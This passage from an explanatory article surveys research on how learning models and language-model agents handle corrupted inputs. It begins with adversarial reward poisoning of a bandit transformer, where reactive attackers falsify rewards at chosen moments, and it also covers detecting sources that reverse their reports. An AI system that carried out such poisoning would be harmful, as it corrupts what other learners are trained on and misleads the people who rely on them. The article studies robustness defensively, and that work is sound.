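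Attackers that react to the learner's behaviour did far more damage than fixed ones. With only 10% of rewards false, they raised the adversarially trained model's regret to 44.6, about twice the level fixed attackers caused with 40%. The share of false rewards is therefore a poor measure of severity when an attacker can choose when to falsify them, and the sample sizes in the table don't protect against such attackers. Training against reactive attackers lowered regret to 21.5 with 10% of rewards false and 37.1 with 40%, but regret with uncorrupted rewards then averaged 17 to 21, with wide margins of error.

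Protection extended to attackers with larger budgets than those used in training. A model trained against attackers with a budget of 1 had regret of 28.5 against attackers with a budget of 3, compared with 63.5 for the original model. This is more encouraging than the mixed results for tables of data.

Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested two navigation tasks, in which the model has to move around to find rewards. One is a grid of 25 squares with two goals, worth 1 and 2 points per step. The other is a three-dimensional room with four coloured boxes, only one of which gives a reward. The model receives its view of the room as small images. The table gives the average true reward per episode, with each model facing attackers trained against it.

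| Task and model | No false rewards | 10% false | 20% false | 40% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, original | 306.8 | 199.0 | 171.9 | 143.5 |
| Grid, adversarially trained | 267 to 280 | 269.9 | 261.0 | 242.2 |
| Room, original | 110.0 | 92.8 | 90.0 | 70.2 |
| Room, adversarially trained | 113 to 124 | 111.1 | 115.5 | 104.8 |

On the grid, adversarial training reduces reward by about a tenth when there is no attack, so it is worthwhile only if attacks are reasonably likely. At 40% poisoning, two standard learning algorithms, natural policy gradient and Q-learning, scored 229 and 225 against their own attackers, close to the adversarially trained model's score. But they needed 100 practice episodes on each new task, whereas the trained model identified the task from its first few steps.

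### What a prompt alone achieves

This robustness comes from training and is stored in the model's weights. The model uses the history in its context to identify the problem it faces, but it had already learned to read falsified histories from thousands of steps with known best actions. It is also a small transformer trained from scratch on bandit and navigation problems, not a language model. Giving the same history to an off-the-shelf language model would not reproduce the result.

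The training also depends on good labels. When the researchers replaced the best arm with the second best in 30% of the training labels, regret rose from 24 to 41 at 40% poisoning and from 13 to 26 with unpoisoned rewards.

Older off-the-shelf models struggled with bandit problems even when no rewards were falsified. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried many prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and only one combination of model and prompt explored satisfactorily. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the best arm only a handful of times in more than 60% of runs and settled on inferior ones. The successful prompt included a hint to explore, an instruction to reason, and each arm's average reward in place of the raw history. Using averages would be a liability under attack, because the model would see only a number the attacker had shifted, and not the separate clusters of true and false rewards.

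Fine-tuning also made a large difference in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025). On a film-recommendation bandit problem, prompted Gemma 2 models barely matched random choice, while a fine-tuned version with 2 billion parameters did about as well as the UCB algorithm.

Some evidence suggests that an off-the-shelf model can tolerate a few false rewards. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 sort requests into as many as 150 categories and told them only whether each guess was right. The best method kept the correct guesses and put a random selection of them in each prompt. On banking queries with 77 categories, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.2% to 72.2%. The method still worked well when 10% of the rewards were inverted. When all the rewards were inverted or removed, the models did almost no better than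 with no examples, so they were learning from the rewards and not just from seeing more queries.

A 10% error rate in the rewards can make far more than 10% of the stored examples wrong. If a model guesses correctly 6.2% of the time and keeps every guess marked correct, inverting 10% of the rewards makes about 63% of its first stored examples wrong. The model can recover because those errors are spread over 76 wrong categories, and because only 10% of newly stored examples are wrong once it guesses correctly half the time. With only two actions, the same initial share of wrong examples could teach it the wrong rule.

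### Checking one reward

In some cases, a learner cannot tell whether the reports it receives are false, however much history it has. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) describes a game with two buttons, only one of which pays. After four rounds, the reported payoffs reverse. Either the buttons have swapped, or the source has begun to report the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same reports from then on.

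One verified result shows whether the learner can trust the source's reports. If an independent check agrees with the report for the same round, the source is honest, because under the rules a source that starts reversing results never stops. If the check disagrees, the learner can recover the true results by reversing every later report.

Nik Khah put such a check in the prompts of two Qwen2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion. The models correctly classified a false source in at least 93% of cases but were much less accurate with an honest one. Even when nothing had changed and the reports had never reversed, the larger Qwen model labelled an honest source false 38% of the time, and Llama did so 26% of the time.

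The models also often failed to act on their judgments about the source. When asked separately which of two new buttons gave a reward, the Qwen models followed the false reports more than 80% of the time, even on histories where they had correctly identified the source as false. Llama acted on its judgment in 37% to 44% of such cases. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they might do better with room to reason. A firm that finds a reversed source could also avoid the problem by correcting the record in software before the model reads it.

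## Heavily damaged inputs and what no example can restore

A missing word can leave a decision-maker unable to determine the right action, just as a source that may have begun to reverse its reports can. If two situations need different actions but produce the same damaged text, the model receives the same input in both, and no example in the prompt can help it distinguish them.

### The information limit

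Suppose the delivery firm leaves parcels with neighbours, and each driver's report says whether to use the neighbour on the left or on the right. Left is correct for 70% of parcels and right for 30%. A bad phone link deletes that word 80% of the time, and nothing else in the report hints at the side. An agent that picks a side at random when the word is missing has a success rate of

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

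Examples can show that left is the more common answer. An agent that always picks left when the word is missing has a success rate of

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76.

No agent can do better from the damaged report alone. The examples also have to reflect how often each action is correct. By the same calculation as for false rewards, 17 randomly chosen examples would give a majority for left about 95% of the time. A prompt with one example for each side would not show that left is correct more often.

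Clean reports would give 100% success, so the 16-point gain from the examples counts as a recovery share of 0.4, even though the examples restored no words. Comparing this gain with the gain on clean inputs doesn't reveal the problem, because the clean score can't rise and all 16 points therefore look specific to corruption. Counting success separately for each action does reveal it, since success rises from 60% to 100% on parcels for the left but falls from 60% to 20% on parcels for the right.

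This kind of gain also grows as the damage gets worse, so the examples would seem to help most when the least of the input survives. If the link deletes the word with probability d, knowing the more common side adds 0.2d to the success rate, which is 2 percentage points when d is 0.1 and 20 when the word is always missing.

Fang and Ke describe the underlying calculation in their account of planning with hidden states. An agent holds a belief, a probability for each state the world might be in, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

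new belief in a state ∝ P(observation | state) × old belief in that state.

If the word is equally likely to go missing in both states, its absence multiplies both beliefs by the same number, so they stay at 70 to 30. Examples can correct the agent's starting belief and show it what an observation means. For instance, they can show that the link loses "right" more often than "left", which makes a gap weak evidence for right. But they can't make an observation informative when it is equally likely in every state.

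A second look can add information. If the agent asks for the report again and the link deletes the word independently each time, the word is missing from both copies in 64% of cases. The success rate becomes

0.36 + 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.808,

or about 81%. It would take eight such looks to reach 95%, and rereading a stored copy of the same damaged report would add nothing. One call to the driver on a good line would settle the matter.

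### How far models recover on their own

Most damage falls short of this limit because ordinary text is redundant. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) measured how well five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters answer damaged questions without help. Two of the three question sets were multiple-choice, one on science and one on common sense, and the third asked about a short passage. They deleted words, replaced them with common ones such as "the" and "of", shuffled the letters inside words, or inserted irrelevant sentences such as "Fish swim". They applied each type of damage at six rates from 10% to 100%.

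Accuracy fell steadily as the corruption rate rose. Deletion and replacement did the most harm, shuffled letters did less, and irrelevant sentences did the least. Accuracy fell more on questions about a passage than on the other two kinds. The irrelevant sentences were probably harmless because they had nothing to do with the question, unlike the distractions on similar topics that greatly reduced reasoning models' performance in other tests.

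Garg and Beck left the answer choices and the answer within the passage intact, so a correct answer doesn't always mean that the model recovered the question's meaning. One science question asks which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands. With about half of it deleted, it reads "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?", followed by four choices: dry palms, wet palms, and palms covered with oil or lotion. A model may well correctly pick dry palms. But the same fragments could have come from a question about the least heat, for which dry palms would be wrong.

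To find where recovery happens inside a model, the researchers ran it on a damaged input and replaced its internal values at chosen positions with those from the clean input. They measured how much this changed the score of the correct answer. The clearest results came from a model with 4 million parameters, trained only on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. In its first layer, a replacement at a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of one at an undamaged position. A few layers later, the undamaged positions mattered more, and by the last layers nearly all the effect came from the final position, where the model produces its answer. The positions that mattered most shifted in the same order in the large language models, but at different depths for different tasks.

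The repair does not seem to depend on the attention heads of any one layer. With 30% of the numbers set to zero, the small model was 67% accurate, and disabling all eight heads in a single layer left it at 65% on average. Information also moves towards the final position, but this is weaker evidence of a special repair process, since any model that answers from that position has to bring the relevant information there.

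Early signs of failure are more useful in practice. Garg and Beck trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal values, to predict from a damaged prompt whether the model would answer wrongly. The probe used only the output of the first block of layers, before the model had written anything. Its mean AUC was 0.78, meaning a randomly chosen failure received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

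When the probe flagged the riskiest 10% of inputs, it caught between 16% and 33% of all failures, depending on the model, and 58% to 77% of the flagged inputs failed. A delivery firm could pass flagged reports to a person, but most failures would still get through. The 0.78 figure also comes from pooling lightly and heavily damaged inputs, so the probe may partly be measuring how damaged the text is. That is still a useful warning, but building the probe requires known failures and access to the model's internal values, and users of a hosted model usually lack that access.

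Fine-tuning made the small model much more resistant to corruption. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers were corrupted. After fine-tuning on sequences with half their numbers set to zero, its accuracy fell to 50% only when 90% were corrupted, and its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed (from 99.9% to 99.7%). Fine-tuning on sequences with 90% of their numbers set to zero, however, lowered clean accuracy to 60%.

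Such a large gain was possible because the sequences are redundant. A list of 40 numbers still has four intact ones after 90% corruption, and if the step is constant, two numbers and their positions are enough to work out the rest. The untrained model failed on sequences that still contained enough information to recover the answer. Missing information is harder to infer with certainty in ordinary language, and the gains for Llama-3-8B were less consistent. They were clearest on questions about a passage and small for irrelevant sentences, which the model already handled well.

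Garg and Beck did not add examples to the prompt, so their results don't show whether a few examples could do what fine-tuning did.

### Shortcuts that look like recovery

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compares prompts with and without examples on texts with every noun deleted. Most of the study concerns a different problem, which is that a model can do well on a damaged text without having worked out its meaning.

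Their main tests, MNLI and ANLI, consist of pairs of sentences. The model has to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To compare systems fairly, the researchers calculated how much of the above-chance performance survived:

share kept = (damaged − chance) / (clean − chance).

Every system that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. OLMo 3 32B, for example, lost 17.5 points on MNLI and 31.5 on the first of ANLI's three rounds. Size made little difference, as OLMo 3 7B kept about as much on MNLI as the 32B version. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, had a much smaller gap, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though it was tested on only 400 items from each.

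The gap probably exists because MNLI contains more shortcuts, which are clues that correlate with an answer but don't establish it. MNLI's writers often used words such as "not" and "never" in contradictions, and these words remain when the nouns are removed. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 54% of the time on MNLI, where chance is 33%. It was right 42% to 43% of the time on ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool strong models.

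Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this explanation by separating the MNLI items that the simple classifier got right from those it got wrong. Without nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the items the classifier got right. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not" and "never", the model lost more on the items the classifier got right, as one would expect if it was relying on those words.

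Memorisation does not seem to explain this result, although MNLI is old and widely copied. Performance fell about as much on items whose first sentence appeared in public training data for the OLMo models as on items whose first sentence did not. The researchers also had two language models write new items after September 2026, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known clues, and had volunteers check them. With nouns removed, all eight language models tested kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%).

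This is strong evidence that shortcuts matter, but they can't explain all the performance that survived. The models kept much of their performance even on the new items without the usual clues, where they may have used subtler clues or the words that remained. The hosted models also showed no consistent sign of using the shortcut on MNLI itself, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis do not settle why.

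General knowledge can have the same effect as a shortcut. On yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance after the researchers removed the evidence passages. The models could often answer from what they already knew.

A delivery agent might learn a shortcut. If the driver who covers the flats always signs off with "cheers", and parcels for the flats usually go back to the depot, the agent could choose the right action from a report in which only "cheers" survived. It would then make mistakes when the driver changed routes. A developer can look for such shortcuts by deleting the words that ought to decide the action and checking how often the agent still chooses correctly.

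Heavy damage can also push a model towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to at least 96% of items on three tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seemed to keep only 22% of its performance on MNLI, but this rose to 49% after the researchers subtracted each answer's average score to remove any constant preference for one answer. Part of the apparent loss was therefore a bias that a simple adjustment could correct. An agent that starts choosing "return to depot" for every garbled report may have the same fault.

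### Five examples without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis prompted the two OLMo 3 models with no examples, five clean ones, or five with the nouns removed. The table shows the percentage of its above-chance performance that each model kept on test items without nouns. The task in RTE, as in MNLI, is to judge whether one text follows from another, and the task in QNLI is to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

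| Test | 7B, none | 7B, clean | 7B, matched | 32B, none | 32B, clean | 32B, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 68 | 67 | 67 | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| RTE | 40 | 35 | 33 | 30 | 33 | 34 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 25 | 28 | 25 | 23 | 31 | 31 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 3 | 18 | 12 | 19 | 19 | 22 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 13 | 18 | 20 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| QNLI | 56 | 56 | 57 | 44 | 56 | 59 |

Averaged over both models and all six tests, examples helped slightly, raising the share from 34.0% to 37.5% whether or not they were matched to the damage. The result for typos was similar. An example without nouns shows that the nouns are missing, which is already obvious, but gives no clue to what they were.

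The larger model's result on QNLI was one of the better ones. The shares imply that clean examples raised accuracy on items with the nouns removed from about 67% to 73%, a recovery share of 0.28. Accuracy on intact items also rose, by 2.5 points, so somewhat more than half of the gain was specific to the damaged items.

Training on damaged items did somewhat better, at least for RoBERTa, a small older model. On MNLI without nouns, it scored 72.8% after ordinary training and 77.7% after training on items without nouns, compared with 87.8% on intact items. Training on damaged items thus recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy.

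### More examples and rising noise

In *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), Khomiakov and Frellsen studied the number of examples and the severity of damage separately. They tested language models as judges, which label or grade data in place of a person. Most tasks were to predict a value from a table row, and four were to judge the sentiment of a text.

Adding 20 examples to the prompt raised the average score on clean inputs by 3 to 4 points.

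| Model | 0 examples | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.3 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 48.6 | 50.3 | 50.9 | 51.5 |

The first five examples produced well over half of each gain. Similarly, the first two examples produced most of the average benefit in the tool-use benchmarks.

Khomiakov and Frellsen then fixed the number of examples at 20, switched to GPT-5 mini, and increased the noise. Accuracy clearly fell on all four text tasks, where they dropped words and added typos. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, the fitted line fell by 21 points per unit for IMDB, a set of film reviews, and by 37 to 42 points for the other three. Length explains IMDB's smaller fall better than the number of labels does. An IMDB review usually expresses its opinion several times, while SST-2 consists of single sentences whose sentiment can depend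 on one word. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that IMDB fell less than a set of reviews with five labels because it has only two, which makes guessing more accurate, but SST-2 also has two labels and had the steepest fall of all.

The results were very different for tables, where adding random noise to the numbers significantly reduced performance on only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 tasks that required a numerical prediction. The researchers treat the lack of a significant drop as a warning that the judge may be relying on shortcuts or memory. Median accuracy on clean data was 62% for the tasks without a significant drop and 69% for the others, although the difference could be due to chance.

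Accuracy can stay the same under noise for other reasons too. The noise may have affected columns that didn't matter, or other columns may have carried the same information. A decision-maker that performs no better than chance on clean data also has little accuracy to lose. Still, stable accuracy under heavy noise is poor evidence of robustness unless the decision-maker clearly used the clean input.

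None of these studies varied both the number of examples and the severity of damage over a range. Garg and Beck varied severity without examples, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared zero and five examples at one level of damage, and Khomiakov and Frellsen varied the number of examples only on clean inputs. Varying both could show how examples help. If they help a model interpret what is left of the text, their benefit should disappear once nothing useful is left. If they only reveal which action is most common, the benefit should keep growing as the damage worsens, as in the case of the two neighbours.

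### A fresh look, active tests and noisy training

When the input has lost the information a decision depends on, the agent has to get it from somewhere else. The simplest way is to ask for a fresh observation, which Xiao, Wang and colleagues tested in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026). Fang and Ke built InfoSeeker, a planner that runs small tests before it acts. A third approach is to prepare the model in advance. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), Chen, Cai and colleagues did this by training agents in noisy environments.

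The table gives success rates in percent. The clean scores come from the same agent without the remedy. For the last row, this means an agent with ordinary training.

| Remedy and model | Damage | Clean | Damaged, without → with | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh observation, Qwen3-14B | Observation two actions out of date | 81.3 | 60.0 → 69.3 | 0.44 |
| Active tests, Gemini Flash 2.0 | Robot arm that misses by a fixed distance | 100 | 6 → 80 | 0.79 |
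| Active tests, GPT-4o | The same | 100 | 12 → 22 | 0.11 |
| Noisy training, Qwen3-8B | Noisy customers and tools in a shop | 46.5 | 31.8 → 36.4 | 0.31 |

The remedies can't be ranked from these rows because the tasks and the damage differ so much. The robot arm isn't strictly a case of corrupted input, since the fault is in how it carries out commands.

Xiao and colleagues used ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, and replaced one observation a quarter of the way through each run with an outdated or empty one. They then continued each run twice from that point, once as normal and once with an extra "look" action that returned the current observation. By comparing the two, they could see which runs succeeded only with the extra look and which failed only with it.

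An immediate extra look at a correct observation made the agent fail six of 93 tasks that it could complete undisturbed. In a wider set of 106 tasks with outdated observations, looking again rescued 17 runs and caused ten to fail. The researchers therefore trained a small program to decide when a fresh look was worthwhile, using signs such as repeated actions and lack of progress. In 300 new runs, some damaged and some not, the program raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and causing two to fail. It never intervened when the observation was correct. Simpler programs that checked only for signs of a faulty observation did almost as well, and the difference could be due to chance.

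Most of the benefit may not have come from the new information. In one test, the fresh look made ten failing runs succeed, and eight of those also succeeded when the researchers hid its result. The agent had already taken four actions since the outdated observation and seen their results, so it may have had little left to learn. The extra step may have interrupted a bad sequence of actions, much as false reports did in the lockbox puzzle. Asking the agent to reconsider its plan, without an extra look, raised success by only 1.5 points.

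InfoSeeker takes the initiative instead of waiting for signs of trouble. It works in a loop:

1. The model plans a few actions whose only purpose is to test its understanding, such as moving the arm to several points and measuring where it ends up.
2. It carries them out and writes a short summary of what it has learned.
3. It plans the task itself using that summary.
4. If the plan fails, it uses the record of the failure to design new tests.

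With Gemini, this raised the success rate on the faulty arm from near zero to 80%. The gain with GPT-4o was small enough that it could have been chance. When a robot's controls were reversed, InfoSeeker succeeded 46% of the time with Gemini, against 18% for the best other method, and 44% of the time with GPT-4o, against 8%. On the hardest block-stacking task, however, it did slightly worse than the best other method with Gemini (34% against 36%) and much worse with GPT-4o (26% against 50%). In the block-stacking failures that Fang and Ke examined, the most common cause was a wrong conclusion from the tests.

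On the paint-mixing task with a dirty container, InfoSeeker had a success rate of 80%, compared with 56% for the plain planner with two worked examples. With wrong labels, where the examples had not helped, InfoSeeker reached only 14%. Making the checks a fixed step worked better than demonstrating them, but it was not always enough. On a simpler block-stacking task, a written hint to the other planners that they might have misunderstood their surroundings raised their best score only from 22% to 28%, while InfoSeeker achieved 62%.

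Active tests are only suitable where a wrong move is cheap, so the delivery agent would be limited to asking the driver.

Noisy training has no such drawback when the agent is in use. Chen and colleagues trained an agent with reinforcement learning on simulated service tasks. They made some customers vague, inconsistent or long-winded, and made some tools return errors or incomplete, misleading or padded results. The agent attempted each task 64 times, and at most half of the attempts contained noise. They started training without noise and increased it only when the agent did nearly as well with it as without it.

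On the shop tasks, this raised Qwen3-8B's score under noise by 4.6 points over ordinary training and its clean score by 1.1 points, so most of the benefit was specific to noise. Ordinary training had already raised the noisy score by 7.7 points, from 24.1% to 31.8%, so making the agent better at the tasks in general contributed more to the total improvement.

The amount of noise mattered as much here as it had for the small model of number sequences. On noisy food-delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 11.8% untrained, 16.0% after training without noise, and 21.5% with the full method. When every training attempt contained noise, it scored 13.3%, worse than after training without noise. An agent that almost always fails during training gets little information about what it should have done.

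Under noise on the shop tasks, the trained agent also made fewer tool calls, 11.4 per task compared with 13.7 after ordinary training, and wrote replies about twice as long. Chen and colleagues see this as greater efficiency, which is reasonable when most of the needed information survives. But when a report has lost the word that decides the action, the agent should ask the driver an extra question, and it will learn to do so only if the training tasks reward asking.
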